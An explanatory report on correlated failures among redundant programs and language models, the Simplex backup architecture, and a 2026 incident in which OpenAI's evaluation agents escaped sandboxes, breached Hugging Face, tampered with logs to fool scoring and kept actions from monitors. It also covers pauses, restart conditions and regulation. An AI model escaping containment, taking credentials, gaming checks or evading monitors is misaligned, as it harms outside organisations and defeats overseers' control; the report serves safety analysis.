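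Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the tests. Based on the individual failure rates, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 of the million tests if their failures had been independent. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the failures were independent at the 99% confidence level.

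The programmers had misunderstood the same difficult points without copying from one another. Every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved students from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when the specification asked them to compare the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. One program with this second fault failed 231 times and another failed 37 times. The first failed on every test that the second failed.

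### The critics and the reply

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a founder of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said it had used a "casual programming process" and too few acceptance tests, that the problem was too small to allow much variety, and that their own experiments had produced different results.

Knight and Leveson answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting the work. They pointed out that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The latest UCLA study had counted identical faults in the code but had not tested whether failures coincided, and faults that look unrelated can still make two programs fail on the same input. That study had also given its programmers 64 pages of specification, including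 detailed algorithms, which left them less room to write different programs than Knight and Leveson's six pages did.

The best evidence in the reply is a replication led by David Eckhardt of NASA. His group, which included one of the critics, tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. The group published the work as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*.

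Critics overstated what Knight and Leveson had claimed. The pair's data show that voting helps, and they did not say it was useless. A single program failed on about 700 of the million tests on average, while a group of three that voted failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the group would have failed on only about one. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate about fortyfold.

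They also suggested that good programs might share so many of their remaining faults because compilers and tests tend to catch slips that only one programmer makes, so the faults that survive may come from common misconceptions. If so, more testing improves each program but also makes the surviving failures more alike.

### The same experiment with coding agents

AI has made extra versions easy to produce. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original missile specification to agents from five coding tools, using models from several companies and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests. The researchers then ran a million random tests, as in the 1986 experiment.

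| Results on a million tests | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Joint failures expected if independent | About 126 | About 115 |
| Joint failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Average failures, one program | About 700 | 387 |
| Average failures, three programs voting | About 40 | 131 |

The agents' programs were better on average than the students', but they did worse in voting groups of three because many of them failed on exactly the same inputs. The worst groups each failed on 419 tests. The comparison between agents and students is rough because the two experiments used different random tests and different reference programs.

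Most of these failures came from one geometry mistake. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. If the points lie almost in a line, the circle through all three is very large, while the smallest circle containing them is only as wide as the distance between the outer two. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' models.

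Ron and colleagues call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful, because voting cut the average number of failures by about two thirds. However, most of that benefit came from outvoting a single bad program, which caused 10,469 failures, more than half of the total. Without it, the average for one program would have been about 173. The bad program had about a one in eight chance of passing 200 acceptance tests and almost no chance of passing 2,000, so a longer acceptance test would have achieved much of the same improvement without having to keep running three programs.

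A study of many smaller tasks reached a similar result. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems in five languages. They first discarded solutions that failed any of three basic tests. A single remaining solution was fully correct 88% of the time, compared with 90% for three solutions voting and 91% for five. Voting achieved only about 44% of the improvement it would have achieved if the solutions had failed independently. When all the solutions came from one model, that figure fell to about a quarter.

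Changing the prompt hardly reduced shared failures, even when the researchers asked for unconventional solutions. Using different models helped more than using different programming languages. Failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, which are often where an engineer wants a backup. However, groups of solutions from one model were correct slightly more often overall than mixed groups. This is probably because more of the strong models' solutions passed the basic tests, so those models supplied more of the single-model groups. A buyer who adds a weak model for variety may lose more accuracy than the variety is worth.

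### Shared mistakes outside programming

Most uses of language models do not produce a program that a computer can test a million times. For *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues therefore used multiple-choice questions, for which many models' answers were already public. They examined 349 models on 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs suited 30 jobs.

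For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. This excludes cases where the models agree because both are right. On the HELM questions, which each have three wrong options, the models matched 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

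A shared developer explains part of the overlap in errors, raising the rate of matching errors by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points on HELM. A shared base architecture, recorded only for Hugging Face, added about 8 points. More accurate models also had matching errors more often, even after the researchers allowed for these links. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average had matching errors about 13 points more often than two average models. A company that picks the two best models from different developers may therefore get less variety than it expects.

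Models from different suppliers can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They start from a standard formula that compares observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

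similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

For example, two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so their results match on 82% by chance. If they actually match on 91%, the similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The researchers refined the formula to count two different wrong answers as a disagreement and to use the probability a model gives to each option.

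Goel and colleagues then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other. They checked whether this was because more accurate models miss only the hardest questions, on which any model would go wrong in the same way. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend, and they did not establish what else does.

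The 2026 programming study points partly the other way. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models overlapped less with other models in the tests they failed, although repeated attempts by the same strong model still failed together. The studies measure different things, since Kim and colleagues count identical wrong answers among a few options, while a program can fail a test with any of countless wrong outputs. The programming study also left out very easy and very hard problems. It is not yet safe to assume that better models will become either more or less independent. The answer may differ from one task to another, so a company that relies on a particular pair of models has to test that pair.

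### Votes among models and models that check models

Suppose three models each misjudge 10% of a hospital's referral letters, and the hospital accepts the majority's judgment. If the models' errors are independent, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of the letters. If half of each model's errors are common to all three, the majority is wrong on about 5.7%. Voting still helps, but it removes less than half of a single model's errors, and the hospital pays for three models.

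Errors are harder to catch when models make the same one. If the wrong models give different answers, there may be no majority, and the system can pass the case to a person. But nobody reviews the case if they give the same wrong answer, because the vote looks confident. The high rate of identical errors that Kim and colleagues found is therefore a problem for systems that treat agreement as a sign of truth.

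A similar problem arises when one model checks another's work. Developers often use a model as a judge because human graders are slow and expensive. Kim and colleagues scored each model's answers against a judge model's answers instead of the correct ones. The judges overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it has made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own developer.

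Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. One large Qwen model from Alibaba marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of those from a larger Llama model from Meta. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had known answers, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. The studies show a correlation and don't prove its cause, but a buyer doesn't need to know the cause to avoid a judge with this bias.

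A checker's value as a backup depends on the share of the first model's mistakes it catches, and its overall accuracy is a poor guide to that share. A checker that is right on 95% of all letters might catch only half of those the first model misread.

People who apply to many employers also have an unplanned backup, because one employer may interview someone whom another wrongly rejects. They lose that backup if the employers make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues simulated twenty firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants independently at random, 0.3% would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, but if one model misjudges an applicant, others are likely to make the same mistake.

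A second model provider can still keep a service running when the main provider has an outage, provided that both do not depend on the same data centre. It protects much less well against wrong answers. Human backups can also have common causes of failure, as when one blackout triggered help requests from many of Waymo's cars to the same remote workers.

### A simple backup for a complicated controller

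*Dissimilar redundancy* uses channels that work in different ways, so they are less likely to share a flaw. Two language models from different companies are only partly dissimilar, since both learned from large and probably overlapping collections of text. The backup can differ much more from the main system when it does not need to be as capable.

Lui Sha and his colleagues developed this idea in the 1990s as the *Simplex architecture*. It has three parts:

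- The complex controller does the normal work and may be too complicated for anybody to prove safe.
- The backup controller is simple enough to verify, and it only has to keep the system safe.
- The monitor watches the system's state and hands control to the backup while the backup can still prevent an accident.

In an invented example, a learned controller drives a warehouse cart at up to 4 metres a second. The backup only brakes, slowing the cart by 2 metres a second every second. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so at top speed it is 16 / 4, or 4 metres.

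The monitor must switch to the backup before the cart is 4 metres from a wall, because it checks the cart only every tenth of a second and the brakes need another two tenths to engage. In that time the cart can travel 1.2 metres, so the monitor must switch at any check that finds the cart at full speed and less than 5.2 metres from the wall. If it waited until 3 metres, the backup would brake correctly but the cart would still hit the wall at 2 metres a second or more. At a steady 2 metres a second, the limit is only 1.6 metres, so the learned controller can still approach a shelf slowly to collect a box.

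The safety argument depends on the brakes, the monitor and the measured distance, so nobody needs to explain why the learned controller drives towards a wall or estimate how often it will. But those parts can still share a cause of failure. If one dirty sensor wrongly shows the wall as 20 metres away, the monitor will not switch in time. The monitor's sensors therefore need their own protection.

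The margin also makes the monitor stop the cart in some cases where the learned controller would have turned away safely. If these stops waste too much time, the warehouse's operators may be tempted to narrow the margin.

*Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives the Boeing 777 as a practical example of the principle. The plane's main flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the older 747.

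Researchers have since applied the design to learned controllers. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, tested it on a rover crossing a field of obstacles and on an artificial pancreas, which doses insulin. Their monitor could return control to the neural network once that was safe, and they retrained the network using its unsafe commands. Cofer and colleagues (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, used monitors to keep a taxiing aircraft safe despite defects in the neural network steering it. These demonstrations covered narrow tasks, but they show that a system can use a learned component safely without proof that the component is correct.

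Simplex needs a verified backup and a clear point at which to switch to it, and open-ended language tasks offer neither. Nobody can write a small, verified program that gives an acceptable answer to any medical or legal question, or measure how far a conversation is from harm the way a sensor measures the distance to a wall. A refusal is simple to produce but not always safe, for example when somebody asks what to do about a child who has swallowed bleach. When Anthropic's classifier blocks a request to Claude Fable 5 and the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, the arrangement resembles Simplex, but the monitor and the backup are both learned models that nobody has verified.

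Some parts of an agent's work are closer to the warehouse cart. Before an agent deletes a database, a short program can check whether a separate copy exists. If none does, the safe response is to keep the data. Engineers can add such monitors for actions that a program can recognise, even when they cannot verify the reasoning behind them.

### When a backup makes a system less safe

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), by the political scientist Scott Sagan, discusses proposals to protect nuclear sites with more guards and argues that extra redundancy can reduce safety. Additional parts bring new kinds of failure, as Perrow also argued, and one part may disable the others. A guard may steal from the site. People may do less because they expect someone else to catch a mistake. Managers who feel protected may take greater risks, as NASA's managers did when they trusted the Challenger's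 second seal.

A hypothetical example shows how large the second effect could be. Suppose a clerk catches 80 of every 100 mistakes that a referral model makes, which leaves 20. The hospital then adds a checking model that catches 60 of the 100 before they reach the clerk. If the clerk still catches 80% of the remaining 40, only 8 get through. But if she trusts the checker and catches only 30%, 28 get through, which is more than the 20 that got through without the checker.

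High-reliability researchers reply that redundancy is one reason some hazardous organisations have so few accidents. On an aircraft carrier, several people watch each landing, and more than one of them can call it off. Training and a shared sense of responsibility are meant to keep them from leaving the job to one another. The voting results also count against the strongest form of the claim, because Knight and Leveson's groups of three failed far less often than single programs, even though the programs' failures were not independent.

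Sagan's argument is still a good reason not to count backups as a measure of safety. The voting experiments didn't include people who could become careless or managers who could raise the speed. A company can test for carelessness by slipping known errors into the clerk's work before and after it installs the checker. It can guard against overconfidence by not giving the main model more freedom just because a backup exists.

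### What evidence a rule could require

If a rule only requires a backup model, a company could comply by using a copy of its main model. The rule should instead require the company to run both models on the same cases and report how often they fail together.

Suppose a hospital tests its referral model and the proposed backup on 10,000 letters, and each misreads 200. If their errors were independent, both would be expected to misread the same 4 letters (200 × 200 / 10,000), but in the test both misread 60. The backup therefore correctly reads 140 of the 200 letters that the main model misreads, or 70%, compared with 98% of all letters. The regulator should limit the number of joint failures rather than the similarity of the models, because a backup that guesses at random is very different from the main model but of little use.

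The test should include hard inputs as well as ordinary letters. Nogueira and colleagues found more overlap on edge cases, so the company should report results separately for poor scans, rare diseases and other hard inputs. Some of the test letters should be new and secret so that neither model has seen them in training. The company should also repeat the test when it changes either model, because an update can remove the models' independence.

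Disclosing what the channels share, such as the developer, base model, known training data, cloud provider, sensors and written instructions, would help inspectors know where to look. Disclosure cannot replace the test, as the close match between the Google and Writer models shows. The test need not be expensive. Kim and colleagues used answers that leaderboards had already collected, and they urge leaderboard operators to publish correlations regularly. They also note that New York City requires companies to audit hiring algorithms, but that researchers have done little to study correlations between models or the effects of several firms sharing an algorithm.

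Testing is of limited use when failures must be extremely rare, because it requires so many cases. By the rule of three, a company needs about three million cases without a joint failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million. Critical systems in commercial aircraft may have no more than about one failure in a billion hours. Showing this by the same rule would take about three billion hours without a failure, which is more than 340,000 years of operation. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

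A rule can deal with this by assuming that channels fail together unless tests show otherwise. A company that has not tested its channels together could count the second one as protection against outages, but not against wrong answers. A company with good test results could claim the joint failure rate it measured, but could not claim a lower rate by multiplying the two individual rates. If the service needs more safety than the measured rate supports, the company would have to add something that does not depend on a second model, such as a simple verified backup, a limit on what the system may do, or enough trained people to take over the work.

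## OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, and the pause and restart that followed

AI developers train and test models in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer whose programs should not be able to affect anything outside it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating left their sandboxes and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI took more than a week to find out. It paused part of its most advanced training, restarted it, and paused again in September after another agent reached the internet.

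The agents were taking a test of hacking skill and went looking for the answers. OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards found in the versions its customers use, because the test was meant to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the instructions and software around the public ChatGPT can cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. Tests of dangerous abilities therefore need stronger containment than ordinary use does, to make up for the missing safeguards.

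The test also gave the agents no good way to stop. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident came from those 198. OpenAI now plans to reward models in training for recognising a broken task and stopping or asking for help, which would give them a fail-safe response.

### The timeline

The dates up to July come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, and the later ones from the company's public statements.

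| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents in training reach the internet without permission, and an internal team notices at about this time |
| 27 June | Staff investigate a security alert and let the evaluation behind it continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of an internal software service, and takes it offline |
| 7 July | Hacking evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
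| 11–13 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's systems and copy private code and data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert and begins to stop the evaluations |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack and tells Hugging Face |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it paused some training for two weeks |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned training run |
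| 20 September | Another agent in training reaches the internet, and OpenAI pauses again |
| 1 October | Training resumes |

### Warnings before the attack

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes how OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, the on-call staff traced an alert to a hacking evaluation and found that its agents were exchanging messages through an internal service. They advised that nobody needed to stop the evaluation. They may have been reassured that the activity came from the company's own test rather than an intruder.

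Eight days later, the leaders handling the outage of that service did not know about the agents' messages or understand their significance, although other staff had seen them. Responders removed the credentials that agents had misused, closed the weakness they had found and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents found another weakness and were on the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July.

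The sandboxes were separate, but many of them depended on this one service, which made it a shared point of failure. OpenAI has since removed the service from the research environment. It has also put independent network controls around the sandboxes, so a fault in one layer should not give agents a way out.

### How OpenAI found out

The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI's own systems, which was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. Two days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. It had detected the attack and started to recover before it heard from OpenAI, but a smaller organisation might not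 have noticed the attack.

OpenAI was also slow to act on the alert, which arrived at 12:03 PM UTC. At 2:43 PM, agents gained access to 956 stored secrets, including keys and security credentials. Staff began to stop the evaluations at 5:37 PM.

Under a rule OpenAI has since adopted, teams that receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, this would have meant a pause at about 12:33 PM, more than two hours before the agents reached the secrets. The rule would also have required staff to justify continuing the evaluation on 27 June, rather than stopping it. However, OpenAI wrote the rule for a new system that monitors models' behaviour, while the alerts in June and July came from ordinary security tools. The rule will prevent a similar mistake only if OpenAI treats alerts from those tools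 as equally serious.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) explains how the monitoring works. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activity at every *token*, the short piece of text a model produces at each step. If they detect something suspicious, automated investigators review the model's actions and any written reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. Monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

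False alarms also disrupt work. Suppose the system raises 50 serious alerts a week, 48 of them false, and staff can dismiss 40 of the false ones in time. They then pause ten activities, eight of them needlessly. Researchers can probably tolerate this if each pause lasts an hour, but if each one ruins a week of training, managers will be tempted to raise the threshold for an alert.

The rule also depends on the staff on call responding. As a fail-safe, OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if they do not respond quickly.

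OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but it isn't a fair test, because the company improved the monitoring after studying this incident. A better test would try the monitoring on kinds of misbehaviour that its developers had not seen.

Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. They assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was still expanding it. OpenAI told them it had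 fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Days from event to restart

The next table counts days from the start of each incident. It includes an AI agent's access to an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and three breaches of outside organisations that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. A dash marks an interval with no known date.

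| Incident and start | Developer detects it | Victim learns from developer or officials | Containment | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, 11 July | 8 days | 9 days | 8 to 18 days | 48 days |
| OpenAI's agent in training, 20 September | Same day | — | Same day | 11 days |
| Medicare portal, 18 June | — | 84 days | — | — |
| Anthropic's three breaches, from April | — | — | — | — |

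The Hugging Face case has no single containment date. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on day 8. By day 12 it had reports that every job using the main model's family had shut down, but on day 18 it found and stopped another version from that family. A developer that keeps many versions of a model needs a complete list of where each one is running to know whether it has stopped them all.

How long OpenAI took to tell Hugging Face about its agents also depends on the starting date. Agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials without permission as early as May, though OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected with the July attack. If the count starts on 26 May, when agents first wrote files to Hugging Face, the company took 55 days.

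In the Medicare case, the government learned of the access on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) dates the evaluations behind the three breaches back to April, so the public disclosure came about three months or more after the earliest of them. Anthropic may have told the affected organisations sooner.

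Delays like these may be common. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Late notice makes recovery harder, because an organisation won't know to replace a stolen password until it learns of the theft, and by then it may have deleted the records needed to find out what happened.

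### The August pause

The pause OpenAI announced on 18 August covered only part of its work. For two weeks, the company stopped *reinforcement learning*, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped research jobs in which advanced models could run code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then restored a more limited way to run code and assessed each job before letting it resume. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that smaller training runs and evaluations continued while the largest planned run remained on hold.

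During the recovery, OpenAI used some of the smaller runs to study how the models behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. A complete stop would have been safer in the short term but would have produced less evidence about whether a restart was safe. Help Net Security adds that OpenAI prioritized moving safety research into the secured environments.

The company had another reason for caution, because on 7 August it concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during the development of a model at that level, even if OpenAI never intends to release it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework.

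On 26 August, OpenAI said the largest run was still on hold. It restarted the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*.

### The September pause and the offline environment

On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, an agent in a supposedly offline training environment reached an outside chatbot. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error. OpenAI contained the incident and stopped training its most capable models until 1 October.

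OpenAI used part of that time to have teams of its own agents try to escape. After July, the company had removed many network connections but kept some for services such as logging and checking users' identities. The agents got limited internet access through weaknesses they found in almost all of these services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Some of these weaknesses probably existed when OpenAI restarted its largest run in August. If so, a similar exercise before then might have found them.

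OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes the resulting arrangement as an "offline world". Agents in training use stored copies of web pages and never access the live internet, so an agent that misbehaves on a stored page harms nobody outside. The drawback is that live websites change and respond in ways that stored pages do not, so a model may behave differently when it first encounters the live internet.

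Detection and containment were much faster in September than in July. This comparison makes the new controls look somewhat better than they are, because a single agent reaching a chatbot is a simpler event than an attack by hundreds of agents. Still, unlike in June, OpenAI stopped training before it knew of any serious damage.

### What a restart condition is

A *restart condition* states what must be true before a stopped activity may resume. A useful one specifies a test, the passing result, and the person who decides. It works best if the company writes it before the stop, or at least before seeing the test results, for the same reason that a medical device maker commits to its pass marks in advance.

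OpenAI's published conditions are weaker than this. In August it wanted to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding" with its largest run. *Alignment* means that a model behaves as its developers intend. The company did not say how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell what changed between 26 and 28 August. For smaller jobs, according to its technical report, each restart is subject to controls covering the network, the instructions given to the model, monitoring and review. Without a pass mark, an inspector could check whether those controls exist, but not whether they are strong enough.

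The current ban on live internet access during training has a similar gap. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will lift the ban when better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but that the company has not described those improvements.

This vagueness is defensible because OpenAI did not know in August which weaknesses it would find, and a precise condition could have omitted the one that mattered. A company can address this problem by setting a minimum test that it may add to but not remove. For example, it could require before a restart that attackers with a fixed amount of computing power find no escape route that the monitoring misses, and that staff can stop every copy of the model within 30 minutes in a drill.

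An attack exercise gives more information if two teams work separately. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching and marking some animals, releasing them, and counting how many of a second catch carry marks. Engineers can estimate hidden flaws in the same way:

estimated total = (flaws found by team A × flaws found by team B) / flaws found by both

Suppose team A finds 24 flaws, team B finds 20, and they have 16 in common. The estimated total is 24 × 20 / 16 = 30. The teams have found 28 different flaws, so about two remain undiscovered. If they had only 8 in common, the estimate would be 60. They would have found 36, and about 24 would remain undiscovered. It would then be much too early for the company to restart, even if it had repaired every known flaw.

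The formula assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Two teams of agents running the same model would tend to find and miss the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low. OpenAI used its own strongest models as attackers, so people or another developer's models would make a better second team.

OpenAI reported that its exercise found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitoring. This does not rule out harder routes that a persistent agent could find, and the agents in July were very persistent.

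### What a safety case for training would contain

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before release. A safety case for a training run would have to show that the run is safe enough to start or continue. California requires similar safety cases for robotaxis.

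A safety case would have to cover the several layers of protection that OpenAI describes. During training, OpenAI relies most on sandboxes and monitoring because it cannot yet be sure of the model's alignment. The table below outlines this safety case using OpenAI's published evidence, with an objection that a reviewer could raise to each claim.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible objection |
|---|---|---|
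| The model cannot reach outside systems | Offline environment, several network barriers, attacks by OpenAI's own agents | The attackers may share blind spots with the people who built the barriers |
| Staff would notice an attempt | Tests of the monitoring on past incidents, and of how openly the model reasons | The model may stop writing down its intentions |
| Staff could stop it in time | The 30-minute rule and tools that halt whole groups of evaluations | Nobody has shown that all copies would stop |
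| The model is unlikely to try | Alignment tests throughout training | Behaviour may change during long tasks or when agents meet one another |

These protections, like backup models, can fail together. Suppose a model escapes its sandbox in one attempt in 1,000, and the monitoring misses one escape in 100. Multiplying the figures gives one unnoticed escape in 100,000 attempts. But an agent skilled enough to escape may also be able to hide. If the monitoring misses half of the escapes, the rate is one in 2,000, which is fifty times higher. A safety case should therefore use the monitoring's measured detection rate for agents that have escaped, rather than its average performance on all agents.

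The company also has to specify when its safety case expires. OpenAI's technical report notes that accidental gaps often appear when several seemingly unrelated changes combine over days or weeks. A sound case may therefore become wrong within days, so the company would have to repeat the main tests throughout the run and stop if one fails.

The document's value depends heavily on who reads it. Waymo submits its safety case to a department that can refuse a permit. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group may review the company's conclusions, and a board committee oversees them. The 2025 Preparedness Framework lets OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the group's recommendations. An internal review can still find mistakes, but the people who make the final decision also want the run to finish.

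### What US law requires

California's SB 53 is the main law in force. According to TensorFeed, it covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Since 1 January 2026, these larger developers have had to publish a safety framework and, before releasing a model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks.

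Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The Hugging Face incident may not meet SB 53's definition of a reportable incident. The definition covers loss of control over a model that causes death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring also counts, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce such behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,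 reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents tried to tamper with logs to trick the test's scoring system. A lawyer could argue either way about whether that meets the deception criterion. SB 53's threshold is too high to collect many useful reports if it leaves doubt about an attack on another company by about 1,200 agents sharing a message board.

The requirement for a written plan also achieved less than lawmakers might have hoped. OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May to explain how it meets SB 53 and other rules. The framework has sections on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents, but a month later the staff on call let the evaluation continue.

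New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to large developers, defined by similar thresholds. It gives them 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own frontier-AI measure, SB 315, and the EU has separate rules on reporting incidents.

Shorter reporting deadlines help only after a company has detected an incident. OpenAI told the public about this one a day after it made the connection, well within either state's limit. Most of the delay came before 19 July, when no reporting deadline would have started to run. To shorten that period, a rule would have to require monitoring or set a maximum time for detecting simulated escapes in a drill.

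On 29 September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the Accord's commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so the government cannot use it to stop a training run or impose conditions for restarting one. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require a licence to train a model, and neither these laws nor the Accord creates an industry-wide emergency stop like the one a stock exchange has.

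### Who should decide on a restart

OpenAI's staff could stop the evaluations on the day of the July alert because they controlled the computers and needed no one's permission. An official would have needed time to understand the alert. The company also knows which jobs are risky, so it could restart safety research before other work. A regulator with less knowledge might have stopped all the work or the wrong parts of it.

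The pauses are also some evidence that a company will accept losses without being ordered to. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said the company was committed to higher safety standards even when they slowed development, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. OpenAI also held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra. But both training pauses followed an escape, and a company under more financial pressure might have paused for less time.

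The case for outside authority is strongest at the restart, because a company that stops too early mostly harms itself, while much of the harm from restarting too early falls on organisations such as Hugging Face that had no say in the decision. OpenAI resumed its evaluations on 7 July and its largest run on 28 August on its own judgment, and agents reached the internet after both restarts. The harm in September was minor, and an outside reviewer might have missed the configuration error. But a reviewer with no stake in the schedule could have asked for the attack exercise before the August restart instead of after it.

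OpenAI has so far set the terms for outside investigators. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe six days of work at OpenAI for METR and Redwood. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, but on Redwood's website Wijk and colleagues give a longer period, starting on 26 June. Both periods end before the alert of 19 July, so the investigation did not cover OpenAI's response to it.

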